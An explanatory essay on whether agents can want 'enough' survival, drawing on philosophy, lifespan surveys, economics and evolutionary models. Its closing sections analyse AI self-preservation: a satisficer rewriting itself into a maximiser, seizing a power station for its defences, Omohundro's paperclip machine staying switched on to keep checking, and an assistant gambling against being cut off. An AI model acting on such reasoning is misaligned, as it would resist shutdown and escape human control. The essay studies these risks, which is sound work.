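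Mitchell-Yellin thinks the main threat to a long life is that the things a person values will disappear, and that boredom is the wrong thing to worry about. He argues that if Makropulos has lost all her categorical desires, then by Williams's own standard she is no longer the same woman, so she can't be the one who is bored. He concludes that she must still have some of those desires but no longer identify with them. He therefore explains a person's reasons to live by what she values, which includes what she thinks is good, what moves her and what she is disposed to protect.

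Suppose a ranger lives for the forest he looks after. He might never tire of it, but within a thousand years it could burn down or die of disease. Making himself safer would do little for him unless the forest lasted too. If he had to choose between a better chance of living another century and a better chance that the forest would still be there, he might reasonably choose the forest.

### Wanting what a later self will want

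The other half of Williams's argument concerns new desires. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) asks why we should want to live long enough to pursue projects that we don't care about now.

One reply is that a person's reasons to live aren't limited to the categorical desires she already has. 1000-Word Philosophy argues that a toddler surely has reason to live well into adulthood, even though she has no interest in most of what she will care about at forty, and that the same should be true of an immortal and her later selves. If so, the fact that a person will have a good life and want to go on with it can also be a reason to live.

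Williams might reply that adults are different because they already have a character to preserve. But Mitchell-Yellin notes that people's personalities change a great deal over an ordinary lifetime, and we don't usually conclude they have become someone else. He cites surveys in which people's judgements about identity depended more on moral traits, such as values, than on other psychological or bodily features. A woman who lived for a thousand years could replace her career, hobbies and tastes many times and remain just as honest and kind.

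New desires also overlap with old ones. A woman of thirty may want twenty years to raise a child. By the time she finishes, she may want ten more to write a history of her town, and while writing it she may decide to learn Turkish. She has a reason to live at every stage, although at thirty she had no wish to learn Turkish and no desire that would last a million years.

### Another year, but not eternity

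In *The (un)desirability of immortality*, Pereira and Timmerman distinguish two reasons someone might turn down an endless life. One is that we have no reason to want immortality, and the other is the stronger claim that an immortal life would be bad for us. The woman learning Turkish could accept the first claim and reject the second.

An endless life could be bad without any particular year of it being bad. If the problem is boredom, life must at some point become too boring to be worth living. But if the problem is that life never ends, every year could be good. A person could then consistently prefer each finite life to any shorter one and still rank an endless life below all of them. She would have no favourite number of years.

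The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that living forever would itself be the problem, because the way we value things depends on having limited time. Immortals, he says, would have no real concept of loss, danger or risk, so they wouldn't value safety or health as we do. Greene replies that immortals could still prefer good things sooner. An immortal who gave no weight to anything more than a thousand years away would choose much like someone who expected to live for a thousand years. Greene also quotes the philosopher Niko Kolodny's remark that small children care intensely about many things even though they hardly understand that they will die.

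In his other argument against the claim that an endless life must be bad, Greene takes an ordinary life and changes only the end. Instead of dying, the person enters a machine that keeps her in pleasure forever. Someone who thinks that this whole life must be worthless has to explain how the pleasure ruins everything she did before it, when death would not have. The argument doesn't show that the years in the machine are worth much, but it makes it hard to believe that a good life becomes bad just because it has no end.

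The weaker claim, that we have no reason to want eternity, is compatible with always wanting more time. Suppose a woman always cares equally about each of the next twenty years and not at all about later ones. If her risk of death is 1% a year, she can expect to live for about 18 of those years. She would accept an operation that removed all later risk of death if the operation's own risk of killing her was at most about 10%, since that would also give her 18 of the 20 years on average. She wants to go on living at every age, but never thinks eternity is worth a large risk.

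She may also want to live for as long as she still wants to. Gorman's doubts count much less against this wish than against a choice she could never reverse. Suppose she thinks an elixir is equally likely to give her an endless good life or 500 good years followed by endless misery. If a single dose works forever, taking it is a terrible gamble. If she needs a new dose every century, she can stop taking it once the misery begins, so the misery will last at most a century.

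### Goals that outrank survival

Categorical desires can give people reasons to die as well as to live. For example, a father may have to decide whether to run into a burning house to save his daughter.

Expected-utility theory has no trouble with this choice once his utility depends on more than whether he is alive. Suppose his own survival adds 3 to his utility and his daughter's adds 7. If he stays outside, he will certainly live, but she has only a 10% chance. If he goes in, his chance of living falls to 60% and hers rises to 80%. His expected utilities are

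staying outside: 1 × 3 + 0.1 × 7 = 3.7

going in: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.4.

He should go in, although a survival maximiser would stay outside. With these utilities, he should accept certain death if it raised her chance by more than 43 percentage points. He still has a reason to protect himself. If a sprinkler system could give her the same 80% chance, he should turn it on and stay outside, which would raise his expected utility to 8.6. The example also assumes that his death wouldn't make her life worse. If she had nobody else to look after her, he would have more reason to be careful.

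People also risk their lives for principles. In these cases, the outcome has to include what the person did as well as whether she lived. Suppose a prisoner can either betray her friends and go free or refuse and risk execution. She assigns a utility of 10 to living without betraying them, 8 to living after betraying them and 6 to dying loyal. If refusing carries a risk r of death, its expected utility is 10 − 4r, so she should refuse when the risk is below 50%. If living after betraying them had a utility of only 5, she should refuse even if execution were certain.

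She can refuse in this way without giving loyalty lexical priority over survival. Even if she would rather die than betray her friends, she might accept a one-in-a-million risk of exposing them if escaping would save her life. Someone who gave loyalty lexical priority would have to refuse that risk.

The theory allows almost any aim, including ones that call for sacrifice, because the outcomes can include whatever a person cares about. But her choices must still be consistent. If the prisoner would rather stay loyal and live than stay loyal and die, she can't consistently refuse to betray her friends when refusing carries a 60% risk of death, then betray them when the risk is 40% and nothing else has changed.

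Some of these goals will succeed or fail only after the person is dead. The ranger may confront armed loggers because he would rather die and have the forest survive than outlive it, even though he would never know whether his death saved it. Nagel thinks an event after death, such as an executor ignoring a man's wishes, can be a misfortune for the dead man, which Epicurus must deny. The ranger's choice fits expected-utility theory on either view, because utility represents his preferences, and he can prefer outcomes that he won't experience or that aren't good for him.

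If most of the value of survival comes from things like children, work and pleasure, a person may not want survival for its own sake. Mitchell-Yellin notes that Williams thought nobody could want to remain alive without other desires to support that one. In his revised essay, Nagel gives survival more independent value because he thinks conscious experience counts for something even when nothing especially good is happening.

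A woman whose children are grown, whose friends have died and whose work is in good hands might gladly accept another year of being awake and comfortable, even if she would do nothing she particularly cares about. She might still see no point in a year spent in a coma. She would then want to go on being conscious for its own sake, and want her body to survive only because she needs it to be conscious.

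## How much survival do people want, and what do they give up for it?

Most people want to live longer than they can expect to, but not much longer. In the spring of 2013, interviewers asked 2,012 American adults how long they would like to live. According to Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond*, 69% named an age from 79 to 100, 14% named 78 or less, and 9% wanted to live past 100. The median answer was 90, about 11 years above life expectancy at the time.

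In September 2025, Pew Research Center asked another 8,750 adults, "If you had a choice, until what age would you want to live?" (*American Trends Panel Wave 178*, 2025).

| Age named | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Younger than 80 | 16% |
| 80 to 89 | 23% |
| 90 to 99 | 24% |
| 100 to 119 | 23% |
| 120 or more | 7% |
| No answer | 8% |

The median was 90 again. More people seem to want to reach 100 than in 2013, but the earlier survey grouped those who said exactly 100 with those who named younger ages, so it's hard to tell how much opinion has changed. The 2025 form capped answers at 200, so someone who wanted to live forever had to enter 200. This makes the average of 91 slightly misleading but doesn't affect the median.

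People in groups with higher life expectancies don't necessarily want to live longer. Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they're 91* (2025) reports that men want to reach 93 on average and women 88, although women live about five years longer. Black Americans, whose life expectancy at birth is 74, want to reach 95, while Asian Americans, whose life expectancy is 85, want to reach 85.

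Answers also depend on how the question is asked. Verasight's *More Americans pick 90 or older as the right age to die* (2026) asked 1,000 adults for the ideal age to die, "considering both quality and quantity of life", and 44.6% chose 90 or older. That answer includes both people who want to die at 91 and people who want to live for a thousand years. The Oxford Longevity Project's *The Global Longevity Survey* asked people in many countries directly about living forever, and 37.4% wished to while 37.4% did not. The share who wished to was 54.9% in India and 16.4% in Japan.

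Some people want shorter lives than they will probably have. *How Long Would You Like to Live?* cites a 2018 internet survey of 1,500 Japanese people, who wanted to live to 77.1 on average, when life expectancy was 81.1 for men and 87.3 for women. Those who wanted shorter lives tended to be worried about old age, short of money, ill or lonely. They may have assumed that their old age would be bad, in which case we can learn little from their answers about how much they would want a good one.

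### If good health lasted

Researchers can check this by asking people to imagine that they will stay healthy. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, asked 1,000 people whether they would like to live to 85, 120 or 150, or indefinitely. Each person answered for three situations: staying young in both mind and body, only in mind, and only in body.

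When only the mind or only the body stayed young, about 65% of respondents chose a lifespan of 85 years, the shortest option. When both stayed young, only 20% chose 85, and 42% chose to live indefinitely. Of those who had chosen 85 in either of the first two cases, 70% switched to 120 or more when both stayed young. The same people answered all three versions, so differences between respondents can't explain the change. But seeing all three could also have let them guess what the researchers hoped to find.

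The effect was smaller when Donner and colleagues repeated the survey with 1,500 people on another platform, where 74.4% wanted to live to at least 120 with guaranteed health and 57.4% without it. Even 57.4% is surprisingly high, given that only 7% of Pew's respondents named such an age in 2025. People who type in a number may think of ages they have heard of someone reaching, whereas people who see 120 on a list may be more likely to consider it.

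A guarantee of health made much less difference in Singapore. Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications*, analysed answers from 2,003 adults whom students had visited at home in 2024. When asked how long they would want to live if they could keep their best physical and mental health forever, about 65% chose a lifespan of 60 to 90 years, and only about 8% wanted more than 120.

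Part of the contrast with the American survey may come from the answer choices. An American who wanted to reach 95 had to choose between 85 and 120, while a Singaporean could choose "more than 90 years and up to 120". This difference can't explain why five times as many Americans wanted to live past 150 as Singaporeans wanted to live past 120. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that culture affects how long people want to live, whatever researchers assume about health. The samples also differed, since the Americans answered through a market-research website.

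People who want to live only to 90, even when promised lasting health, come closest to showing satiation in length of life. The interviewers didn't ask them to pay for extra years, so a tight budget can't explain their answer. But they may have doubted the guarantee, or pictured themselves healthy at 120 with no money and no living friends, since the interviewers promised only health.

Another possible reason is that they had finished what they wanted to do. If people want to live mainly for the sake of categorical desires, as Williams thought, those with more left to achieve should want longer lives. Rosenthal and colleagues asked people whether they had achieved enough, or wanted to achieve more, in areas such as learning, wealth and helping society. Those who wanted to achieve more did want to live longer, but the link was weak. Together with age, gender, education and ethnicity, these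 aspirations explained only 4% of the variation in desired lifespan. The researchers admit that their coarse 30-year answer bands could have hidden a stronger link. Their list also contained general aims such as being rich, and left out more specific reasons many people have to live, such as a particular grandchild.

### Wanting more years and doing something about it

Wanting a long life doesn't reliably lead people to act to extend their lives. The Singapore survey also described existing medicines, such as diabetes drugs, that might keep healthy people well for longer. About a third of respondents were willing to take them. Willingness was almost unrelated to how long respondents wanted to live, but it depended strongly on whether they thought the drugs would improve their health.

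Buder and Biró (2026), in *Longevity*, surveyed 5,000 people in Germany, the United States, France, Sweden and Japan. In every country a large majority put enjoying life ahead of living longer, and only a minority would make deliberate sacrifices for a long and healthy life. Asked what they would do with additional healthy years, people most often named leisure, travel, family and friends. An agent with several aims would behave this way, since someone who wants more years to enjoy them has little reason to give up much enjoyment to get them.

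Many people would also trade length of life for quality. In National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, 64% of American respondents said they would accept a shorter life if it spared them physical and mental decline. *Willingness to Live Under Impairment* (de Couto, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2024) studied 790 Germans aged 39 to 90. Middle-aged participants who feared becoming a burden were less willing to live with an impairment. They would be giving up years partly for other people's sake, so their answers don't measure what those years would be worth to them alone.

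### Choosing between treatments

Seriously ill patients have to make choices that most survey respondents only imagine. McNeil and colleagues interviewed lung-cancer patients in 1978 and found that, for several of them, a dislike of immediate death made radiation look better than surgery, even though surgery might have given them longer lives.

This attitude can be consistent. If radiation gave a patient four certain years and surgery gave her a 90% chance of six, she should choose radiation whenever the next four years were worth more than 90% as much to her as the six. Perhaps she values those four years so highly because she wants to see a daughter's wedding or has affairs to settle.

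But a dislike of immediate death can also come from how a doctor describes the treatment. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. They found that surgery was substantially more attractive when they gave people the chance of living instead of the chance of dying. It was also more attractive when they gave life expectancy instead of the chances of surviving to various dates, or when they named the treatments. The physicians reacted in the same way as the patients and students.

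A 90% chance of living is the same as a 10% chance of dying, so no utility function over lifespans can explain a preference that changes with the wording. Part of what looks like a considered wish to protect the near future may therefore come from hearing the word "dying", and we can't measure how much from studies that use only one wording. The preference for life-expectancy figures is harder to judge, because a single average doesn't show how many people die early, and someone who cares especially about the next few months may reasonably want to know that.

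Not all patients avoid risk, either. *Incorporating risk preferences of patients in the valuation of immune checkpoint inhibitors*, a review of how to value certain cancer drugs, describes lung-cancer patients who are willing to take risks for a small chance of surviving much longer than average. Researchers sometimes call the value patients place on such a chance the "value of hope". Suppose one drug gives a patient twelve months for certain, and another gives him a 20% chance of five years and an 80% chance of three months. The second drug averages slightly more than fourteen months. If he expects to spend the year in treatment and out of work, a certain twelve months may not be worth much more to him than three, so he has good reason to take the gamble.

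### More time than someone can bear

Some people in poor health want to live only a limited number of further years. Health economists call this limit the maximal endurable time. Abellan (2024) gives the example of a state of health that someone considers better than being dead for the first five years and worse after that. The value of living in this state rises with its duration at first and then falls.

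This differs from satiation. Suppose each of the first five years in such a state adds 1 to a man's utility and each later year subtracts 1. Five years are worth 5 to him, eight are worth 2, and ten are worth 0, so he would be indifferent between living ten years and dying now. A man who was merely satiated after five years would be indifferent between five years and ten. The first man would refuse even a free treatment that turned his five years into eight, but he would still want a better chance of surviving the first five.

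Researchers study these limits by asking people to compare different lengths of time in a described state of health. Stalmeier, Lamers and colleagues (2007), in *On the assessment of preferences for health and duration*, asked people whether they would rather live in a given state for a given time or be dead. Respondents valued moderate and severe states less as the time grew longer. The method affects how often such limits appear. When respondents ranked whole lives that combined periods of good and bad health, few showed a maximal endurable time, although many rated the severe state as worse than death.

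Healthy people may also misjudge where their limits would lie. Weyler and Gandjour (2011) gave a description of depression to 159 people in Germany. Those who had been depressed were more likely to show a maximal endurable time than those who had not. Experience seems to have made a long spell of depression look worse, even though people often adapt to an illness and find it less terrible than they feared. The respondents came from two convenience samples, so the difference may not hold for everyone.

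These studies fit the American finding that people want far more years if their minds and bodies stay young. Both suggest that the years people turn down are often bad ones. They provide much less evidence about whether people would tire of good years.

### The price of a small risk

Economists can also measure in money what people give up for safety. They compare the wages of dangerous and safe jobs, or survey people about how much they would pay for a small reduction in risk. They express the result as the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money for survival probability.

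For 2024, the US Department of Transportation set this value at $13.7 million. To find what that implies for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, we multiply:

$13,700,000 × 1/10,000 = $1,370.

The older estimates that Hall and Jones cited, of about $2 million to $9 million, would put it between $200 and $900. Prices and incomes have risen since, which explains some of the gap.

The sum looks large for the amount of life it buys. For someone with 40 years left, removing a 1 in 10,000 risk of immediate death adds about a day and a half to her life expectancy. For someone with eight years left, it adds about seven hours. If people paid only for expected years, the older person would pay about a fifth as much. But she may have more savings and less time to spend them, so she could reasonably pay more than that. The Department of Transportation uses the same value for people of all ages and incomes,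 so we can't use its figure to learn how the desire for safety changes with age.

People with more money tend to pay more for safety. In the studies that Hall and Jones relied on, the value of a statistical life grew about twice as fast as income. At that rate, someone whose income rose by 10% would pay roughly $1,640 instead of $1,370. This is some evidence that people stop buying safety because of its price rather than because they are satiated. Someone who already had all the safety she wanted would have no reason to buy more after a pay rise.

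Anyone who pays even a dollar for a safer car isn't satiated in safety at that point. But an average value of $13.7 million is possible even if some people would pay much more and others nothing.

### What natural selection favours

Natural selection favours traits that spread through descendants, so it need not have made people survival maximisers. An animal has to survive long enough to breed, but one that lives safely without breeding leaves no descendants.

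*Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (Okasha 2011) describes an animal that can look for food either in a rich area with many predators or in a poor area with few. More food means more offspring, so selection doesn't always favour the safer area. Survival matters here only because it affects how many offspring the animal leaves.

Evolution could still produce a strong fear of death. Robson asks why animals would have feelings such as the pleasure of eating if only offspring count. He answers that an individual has too few offspring to learn from them which choices work. An animal that inherits a liking for nourishing food can act as if it had the experience of many ancestors. The same reasoning seems even stronger for danger, because no animal can learn from its own death. On this account, people fear falling or drowning because such fears helped their ancestors leave descendants. People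 can have these fears without a general aim of living as long as possible.

People may also need feelings to act on what they know. Robson describes an experiment in which people drew cards from four decks. Two decks paid less each time but made money overall, and the other two paid more but sometimes led to very large losses. Healthy people began to avoid the losing decks before they could explain why, and their skin showed a stress response. People with damage to a particular part of the frontal lobe had no such response, and they kept choosing the losing decks even after they understood why those decks were worse. If people need to feel a risk to avoid it, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death may prompt too little feeling for them to act.

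Evolutionary models often assume that selection favours the largest expected number of offspring. In *Evolution of Risk Aversion*, Levy instead considers the chance of having descendants forever. He compares two types of animal that breed without mating and pass their type on to all their offspring.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no offspring | 30% | 80% |
| Number of offspring otherwise | 2 | 9 |
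| Average number of offspring | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Average number of descendants in generation 20 | about 840 | about 127,000 |
| Chance of having descendants forever | 57% | 16% |

To calculate the chance of descendants forever, let x be the probability that a type A animal's line eventually dies out. The line ends if the animal has no offspring, which has a probability of 0.3. It also ends if the animal has two offspring and both of their lines die out, which has a probability of 0.7 × x². So

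x = 0.3 + 0.7x².

The relevant solution is 3/7, or about 43%, so the line has a 57% chance of lasting. For type B, the equation is x = 0.8 + 0.2x⁹, and x is about 84%. Type B has far more descendants on average because a few of its lines become enormous, but most soon disappear.

On this measure, each extra offspring adds less than the one before. If an animal's offspring are all type A, the chance that at least one of their lines lasts forever is 57% with one offspring, 82% with two, 92% with three and 97% with four. The offspring work like backup copies of an agent that wants to survive indefinitely. Levy considers gambles on how many offspring an animal will have. He proves that if every risk-averse agent would prefer one such gamble to another, the preferred gamble also gives a better chance of having descendants forever. In his numerical examples, choices based on this measure closely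 match a utility function that economists already use, in which a person's attitude to gambling a given share of her wealth doesn't depend on how rich she is.

This caution applies to the family line, not the individual. Suppose an animal raises either two young or none. A timid animal has a 90% chance of reaching old age but raises two young only half the time. A bold one has a 50% chance of reaching old age but raises two young 70% of the time. The timid animal leaves one offspring on average, and Levy shows that a line can last forever only if the average is above one. So its line will certainly die out, while the bold animal's line has a 57% chance of lasting. Karni and Schmeidler's agent would choose to be timid because it cares only about its own survival.

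The model assumes that each animal's luck is independent of the others', so its results wouldn't hold if a drought killed them all. It also assumes that more resources mean more children, which Levy accepts is no longer true of modern societies. He doesn't claim that selection favours only the chance of lasting descendants. If the average number of offspring matters more in some conditions, selection could favour the reckless type B. So these models make it unsurprising that people don't maximise their own survival, but they don't predict how much safety a person will want or show how much she should want. Many people choose not to have children, and few would reconsider because their genes will disappear.

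### Why do people stop buying safety?

Someone who spends little on staying alive may already have as much life as she wants, or she may be short of money, misjudge small risks, expect to be frail, or care more about something else. Her spending would look the same in each case, so researchers have to vary one factor at a time and see whether her choice changes.

| Possible reason | What to change | Result that would support it |
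|---|---|---|
| Not enough money | Offer the same safety for free | She accepts |
| Poor grasp of small risks | Double the reduction in risk, or describe it differently | Her offer barely rises, or changes with the wording |
| Expected frailty | Promise lasting health | She wants many more years |
| Other goals | Remove the conflict with those goals but keep the price | She buys more safety |
| Satiation in years | Offer healthy years for free, with friends and money secure | She still declines |

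Donner and colleagues tested the effect of expected frailty, and the 1982 study of treatment choices tested the effect of wording. Figures for the value of a statistical life can't distinguish between these reasons on their own, because they show only the price at which people stop paying for more safety.

Researchers can check whether people understand what they are buying by doubling the reduction in risk. If a woman would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, she should pay almost $2,000 to remove a 2 in 10,000 risk, as long as neither sum makes her much poorer. If she offers $1,000 in both cases, she may be paying for a general feeling of safety. She could also be satiated after the first 1 in 10,000, so researchers would need to ask whether she would take the additional reduction for free.

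It's better to give the different versions to separate, randomly chosen groups, because people who see them all may try to make their answers consistent. But a good study would also ask some people more than once, since researchers can't otherwise tell how many individuals change their minds.

The lifespan surveys measure only how long people want to live, so they can't show whether people stop wanting a higher chance of survival once it is high enough. Researchers could test for this by offering people a 99% chance of a healthy life to 90 and asking whether they would like to make it certain without giving anything up. Most people would presumably say yes. If many said no and could explain why, that would be much stronger evidence of satiation than any choice they make when they have to give something up for more safety.

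## Can an agent settle for enough survival?

An agent could decide in advance how much safety is enough. It might aim for a 99.9% chance of surviving the coming year and, once it had that, turn to other things. It would need to choose the period carefully, because a 99.9% chance each year gives it only about a 90% chance of lasting a century.

### Taking the first good enough option

The economist Herbert Simon proposed a model of this kind of choice in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* in 1955. He thought that people lack the information and computing power to find the best of all their options. A chess player, for example, can't compare all of the roughly 10^120 possible games. Simon suggested that people satisfice instead. A satisficer considers options until it finds one that meets a set standard, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains.

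Suppose a woman is looking for a house and will accept any that gives her at least a 99.9% chance of surviving the year. The first house gives her 99.7%, the second 99.92% and the third 99.99%. She takes the second and never visits the third. This may be sensible if she doesn't know what other houses there are or how long it would take to find them. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reviewed more than 60 years of research and concluded that satisficing is typically worse than optimising when people know all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, but can be highly effective when they don't.

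Simon's reason for settling for a good enough option was that better ones are hard to find. That reason doesn't apply if someone offers a house buyer a better house on the same terms as one she already considers good enough.

### Meeting a standard or maximising the chance of meeting it

The woman accepts any option that reaches her standard. An agent that instead maximised its chance of reaching the standard would behave very differently.

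Suppose an agent's shelter is 99% likely to be sound and otherwise has a hidden fault. The agent's risk of death this year is 0.05% if the shelter is sound and 5% if it is faulty. The overall risk is just under 0.1%, so a satisficer that requires a 99.9% chance of survival can stop there. But an agent that wants the highest chance of having a sound shelter will inspect it. One inspection might raise that chance from 99% to 99.9%, and another to 99.99%. The agent never finishes, because it can't be certain that its inspections were reliable.

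A reader of the LessWrong post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* pointed out that satisficing amounts to maximising a new utility function, worth 1 if the agent reaches its standard and 0 if it doesn't. If the standard is being alive at the end of the year, the agent will maximise its chance of surviving until then.

With other standards, such an agent can end up in more danger. Suppose one shelter certainly has an annual risk of 0.11%, which is slightly above the agent's standard. Another is 99% likely to have a risk of 0.09% and 1% likely to have a risk of 50%. The agent should choose the second shelter, because it has a 99% chance of meeting the standard there and no chance of meeting it in the first. Its overall risk of death would then be 0.59%, more than five times the risk in the first shelter.

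A satisficer avoids this mistake but may do too much. It could reach a 99.9% chance of survival by locking its doors, or 99.9999% by seizing the local power station to run its defences. Both options meet its standard, so it has no reason to prefer locking the doors. It needs a further rule for choosing between acceptable options, such as taking the cheapest. But an agent that always took the cheapest would let its chance of survival fall from 99.99% to 99.9% to save a penny.

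*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* is a research programme on agents that aim for a set level. It adds safety criteria, which it compares very roughly to caution, modesty and patience. It also warns that methods that must search many of the possible plans soon become impractical, because the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of situations.

### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

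Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer that can rewrite itself may not remain one. Suppose reaching a 99.9% chance of survival takes a long and complicated plan. The agent could work out the plan itself, or turn itself into a survival maximiser and let the maximiser work it out. A maximiser's choices never give it a lower expected utility than a satisficer's would, so the maximiser will meet the standard if it can be met. If rewriting itself is easy, becoming a maximiser is the simplest way for the agent to meet the standard, but afterwards it will have no reason to stop at 99.9%.

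A reader gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser. Sally wants an expected prize of at least nine paperclips from a game show. She tosses a coin and gets eight if she loses. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected prize before the toss is only 8.5, whereas as a maximiser she would wait for the ten, which raises it to nine. She must therefore become a maximiser to meet her standard. The same is true if the prizes are 98%, 99% and 100% chances of survival and her standard is 99%.

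Other readers replied that Sally could meet her standard without rewriting herself if she planned to turn down the nine and kept to her plan. She would act like a maximiser in this game, but in another game where several plans met her standard, she could choose any of them.

Armstrong's argument shows that a satisficer is allowed to become a maximiser and sometimes has to, but not that every satisficer wants to. An agent that has a 99.9% chance of survival and can easily keep it has no reason to become a maximiser, but it also has no reason not to. This is why Armstrong considered satisficers about as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

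One critic thought Armstrong had created the problem by giving the satisficer a maximiser's utility function and adding the standard for "enough" separately. The critic argued that if Sally's utility stopped rising at nine paperclips, she would be indifferent between staying as she was and becoming a paperclip maximiser. Armstrong answered that she would then already be a maximiser, with a bounded utility function, and the two agreed that they were mostly arguing about words.

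An agent that wants to survive may have a further reason not to rewrite itself. If it counts its present aims as part of what must survive, replacing them could lower its chance of survival by its own criterion. It could instead build a separate maximiser to protect it, but another reader warned that such a helper may keep working after the satisficer has all it wanted.

### When no option is good enough

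An American man of 75 has about a 96.6% chance of surviving the year, and he could probably never raise it to 99.9%. What should an agent do if none of its options meets its standard?

When no option gives an agent a high enough chance of survival, it can't treat them all as equally unacceptable, because it would then be indifferent between a 96% chance and a 10% chance. It could take the safest option, but then it would behave like a survival maximiser whenever it was in danger. A man of 75 whose chance of survival was never high enough would have to give up every pleasure that was even slightly risky for the rest of his life.

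Simon answered that people adjust their standards. Artinger and colleagues explain that someone who keeps finding unacceptable options may lower the standard and go on looking. In the economist Reinhard Selten's theory, a person has a separate standard for each goal and can raise or lower each one depending on what is available. This is probably close to what people do, but the result can depend on luck. If the man lowers his standard to 95% and the next flat he sees gives him 95.5%, he'll take it and never find the one that would have given him 96.5%.

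He could instead accept anything within a tenth of a percentage point of the safest option. This standard adjusts to his age, and it also works when no option is the safest. In the puzzle about naming a number, for example, the agent may name any number from 1,000 upwards. But the agent must know roughly how safe the best option is, which Simon's satisficer doesn't have to work out. It must also apply the rule to whole plans, because giving up a tenth of a point every year for a century adds up to nearly ten points.

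Machine-learning engineers sometimes maximise one measure and require only that the others reach a threshold. A person could similarly choose the most enjoyable life that gives her at least a 99.9% chance of surviving each year. She would have time for music and friends, unlike someone who gave survival lexical priority. But she would let her chance fall from 99.99% to 99.90% for a biscuit, then refuse a further drop to 99.899% for a fortune, even though the second drop is 90 times smaller. Someone who weighs safety against enjoyment has no threshold at which the risks she'll accept change so suddenly.

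### Is it irrational to refuse free safety?

If someone offered to raise an agent's chance of survival from 99.9% to 99.99% and asked for nothing in return, only an agent that already had all the safety it wanted would refuse.

Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, argues that philosophers often confuse two attitudes. Some people want as much of a good as they can get but take less because they also care about something else. Others take less because they don't want more, and Tucker reserves the word "satisficing" for this second attitude. He finds that the usual arguments for satisficing support only the first attitude, and he defends the second against three objections.

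One objection is that a better option always provides some reason to choose it, and that only a competing reason could justify turning it down. Tucker replies that a reason can make a choice acceptable without making it compulsory. In his view, a person who is already well off may accept or decline an improvement, while someone who isn't yet well off must accept it unless there is a reason against it.

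The philosopher Ben Bradley objects that taking less than the best for no reason is gratuitous. Tucker answers that a person who does so can still have a reason. If someone can have a life with nine million units of well-being or one with nine million and one, the nine million are a very strong reason to choose the first life, even though they support the second just as much. The same is true when a person picks one of two equally good options, since the reason for choosing it also supports the other.

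The third objection is that it's incoherent to aim at the best and settle for less. Tucker agrees, but replies that a satisficer doesn't aim at the best. If all she wants is at least nine million units, then nine million gives her what she wants. Tucker claims only to have answered the objections and admits that he has no positive argument for satisficing.

His defence works better for the length or quality of a life than for the chance of living. Someone who settles for nine million units of well-being gets all of them, but someone who settles for a 99.9% chance of survival either lives or dies, and if she dies she hasn't received 99.9% of what she wanted. She could satisfy Tucker's definition only by wanting a 99.9% chance for its own sake, which would be odd. If she wants the chance because she wants to live, she has the same reason to want the remaining 0.1%.

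An agent that accepts any good enough result is also free to make itself less safe on purpose. If it has a 99.99% chance of survival, it may spend effort disconnecting its smoke alarm, as long as its chance stays at 99.9% or above. Chappell (2017) discusses absurd results of satisficing in ethics and concludes that philosophers must be careful about where they use "good enough" in a theory. For survival, the standard could limit how hard an agent has to work. The agent could then stop looking for more safety at 99.9%, but it would not be free to give up safety it already had or refuse safety that took no effort to get.

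### Staying in existence to keep checking

An agent may want more safety only because it helps the agent achieve some other goal. Before Bostrom, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves for this reason.

An agent can always have a reason to keep itself running even if its goal is one it can finish. Suppose a machine wants only to make ten paperclips. It makes them and is 99% sure that it counted correctly. If it stays switched on, it can count again and replace any that are missing, which raises its chance of success to 99.9%. Another count raises it to 99.99%. The machine's utility is bounded, like the survival maximiser's, but it can never be completely certain of success, so it always has some reason to stay in existence and check again.

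This reason to survive can be extremely weak, and in some cases it disappears.

- If checking has a cost, the machine will stop. Suppose each count uses electricity worth 0.001 to it, and success is worth 1. The first extra count adds 0.009 to its expected utility, so it is worthwhile, but the second adds only 0.0009.
- If the goal has a deadline, survival is useless afterwards. A machine that wants ten paperclips to exist at noon on Friday may protect itself until then, but it can't change the result on Saturday.
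- If another machine can check equally well, its own survival adds nothing.
- If the machine can't correct mistakes, it has no reason to look for them unless it also wants to know whether it succeeded.

Designers can also try to make an agent indifferent to how long it runs. One method lets the agent choose repeatedly between short and long runs, and reduces its reward for any length it has already chosen often. Its best policy is then to choose the length at random and do as well as it can in whichever run it gets. If the training works, the agent has a goal during each run but no preference for longer runs.

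Even an agent that cares about future rewards won't always protect itself. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) models an agent that adds its rewards to a budget and has to stop if the budget reaches zero. With a large enough budget, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward. With a small budget, it tends to choose the action most likely to keep it running if it has a long time left, but it gambles if it has little time left.

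In their example, a user will end his conversation with an assistant if his total satisfaction falls to zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one.

| Action | Possible changes in satisfaction | Average change | Average reward with a budget of 10 and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
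| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The last column differs because the assistant can't lose more than the 10 it has. It chooses the very detailed answer, although the moderate one is better for the user on average. Asking for more detail is the only action certain to keep the conversation going, but the assistant gives up 8 units of reward by asking. Giving up 8 to avoid a 5% risk of being cut off is worthwhile only if its future rewards are worth more than 160. So it values survival only for the rewards it can still collect. Making the worst outcome even worse for the assistant wouldn't change its choice in the last round, because it would still lose only 10.

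### When a reward-seeker becomes a survival agent

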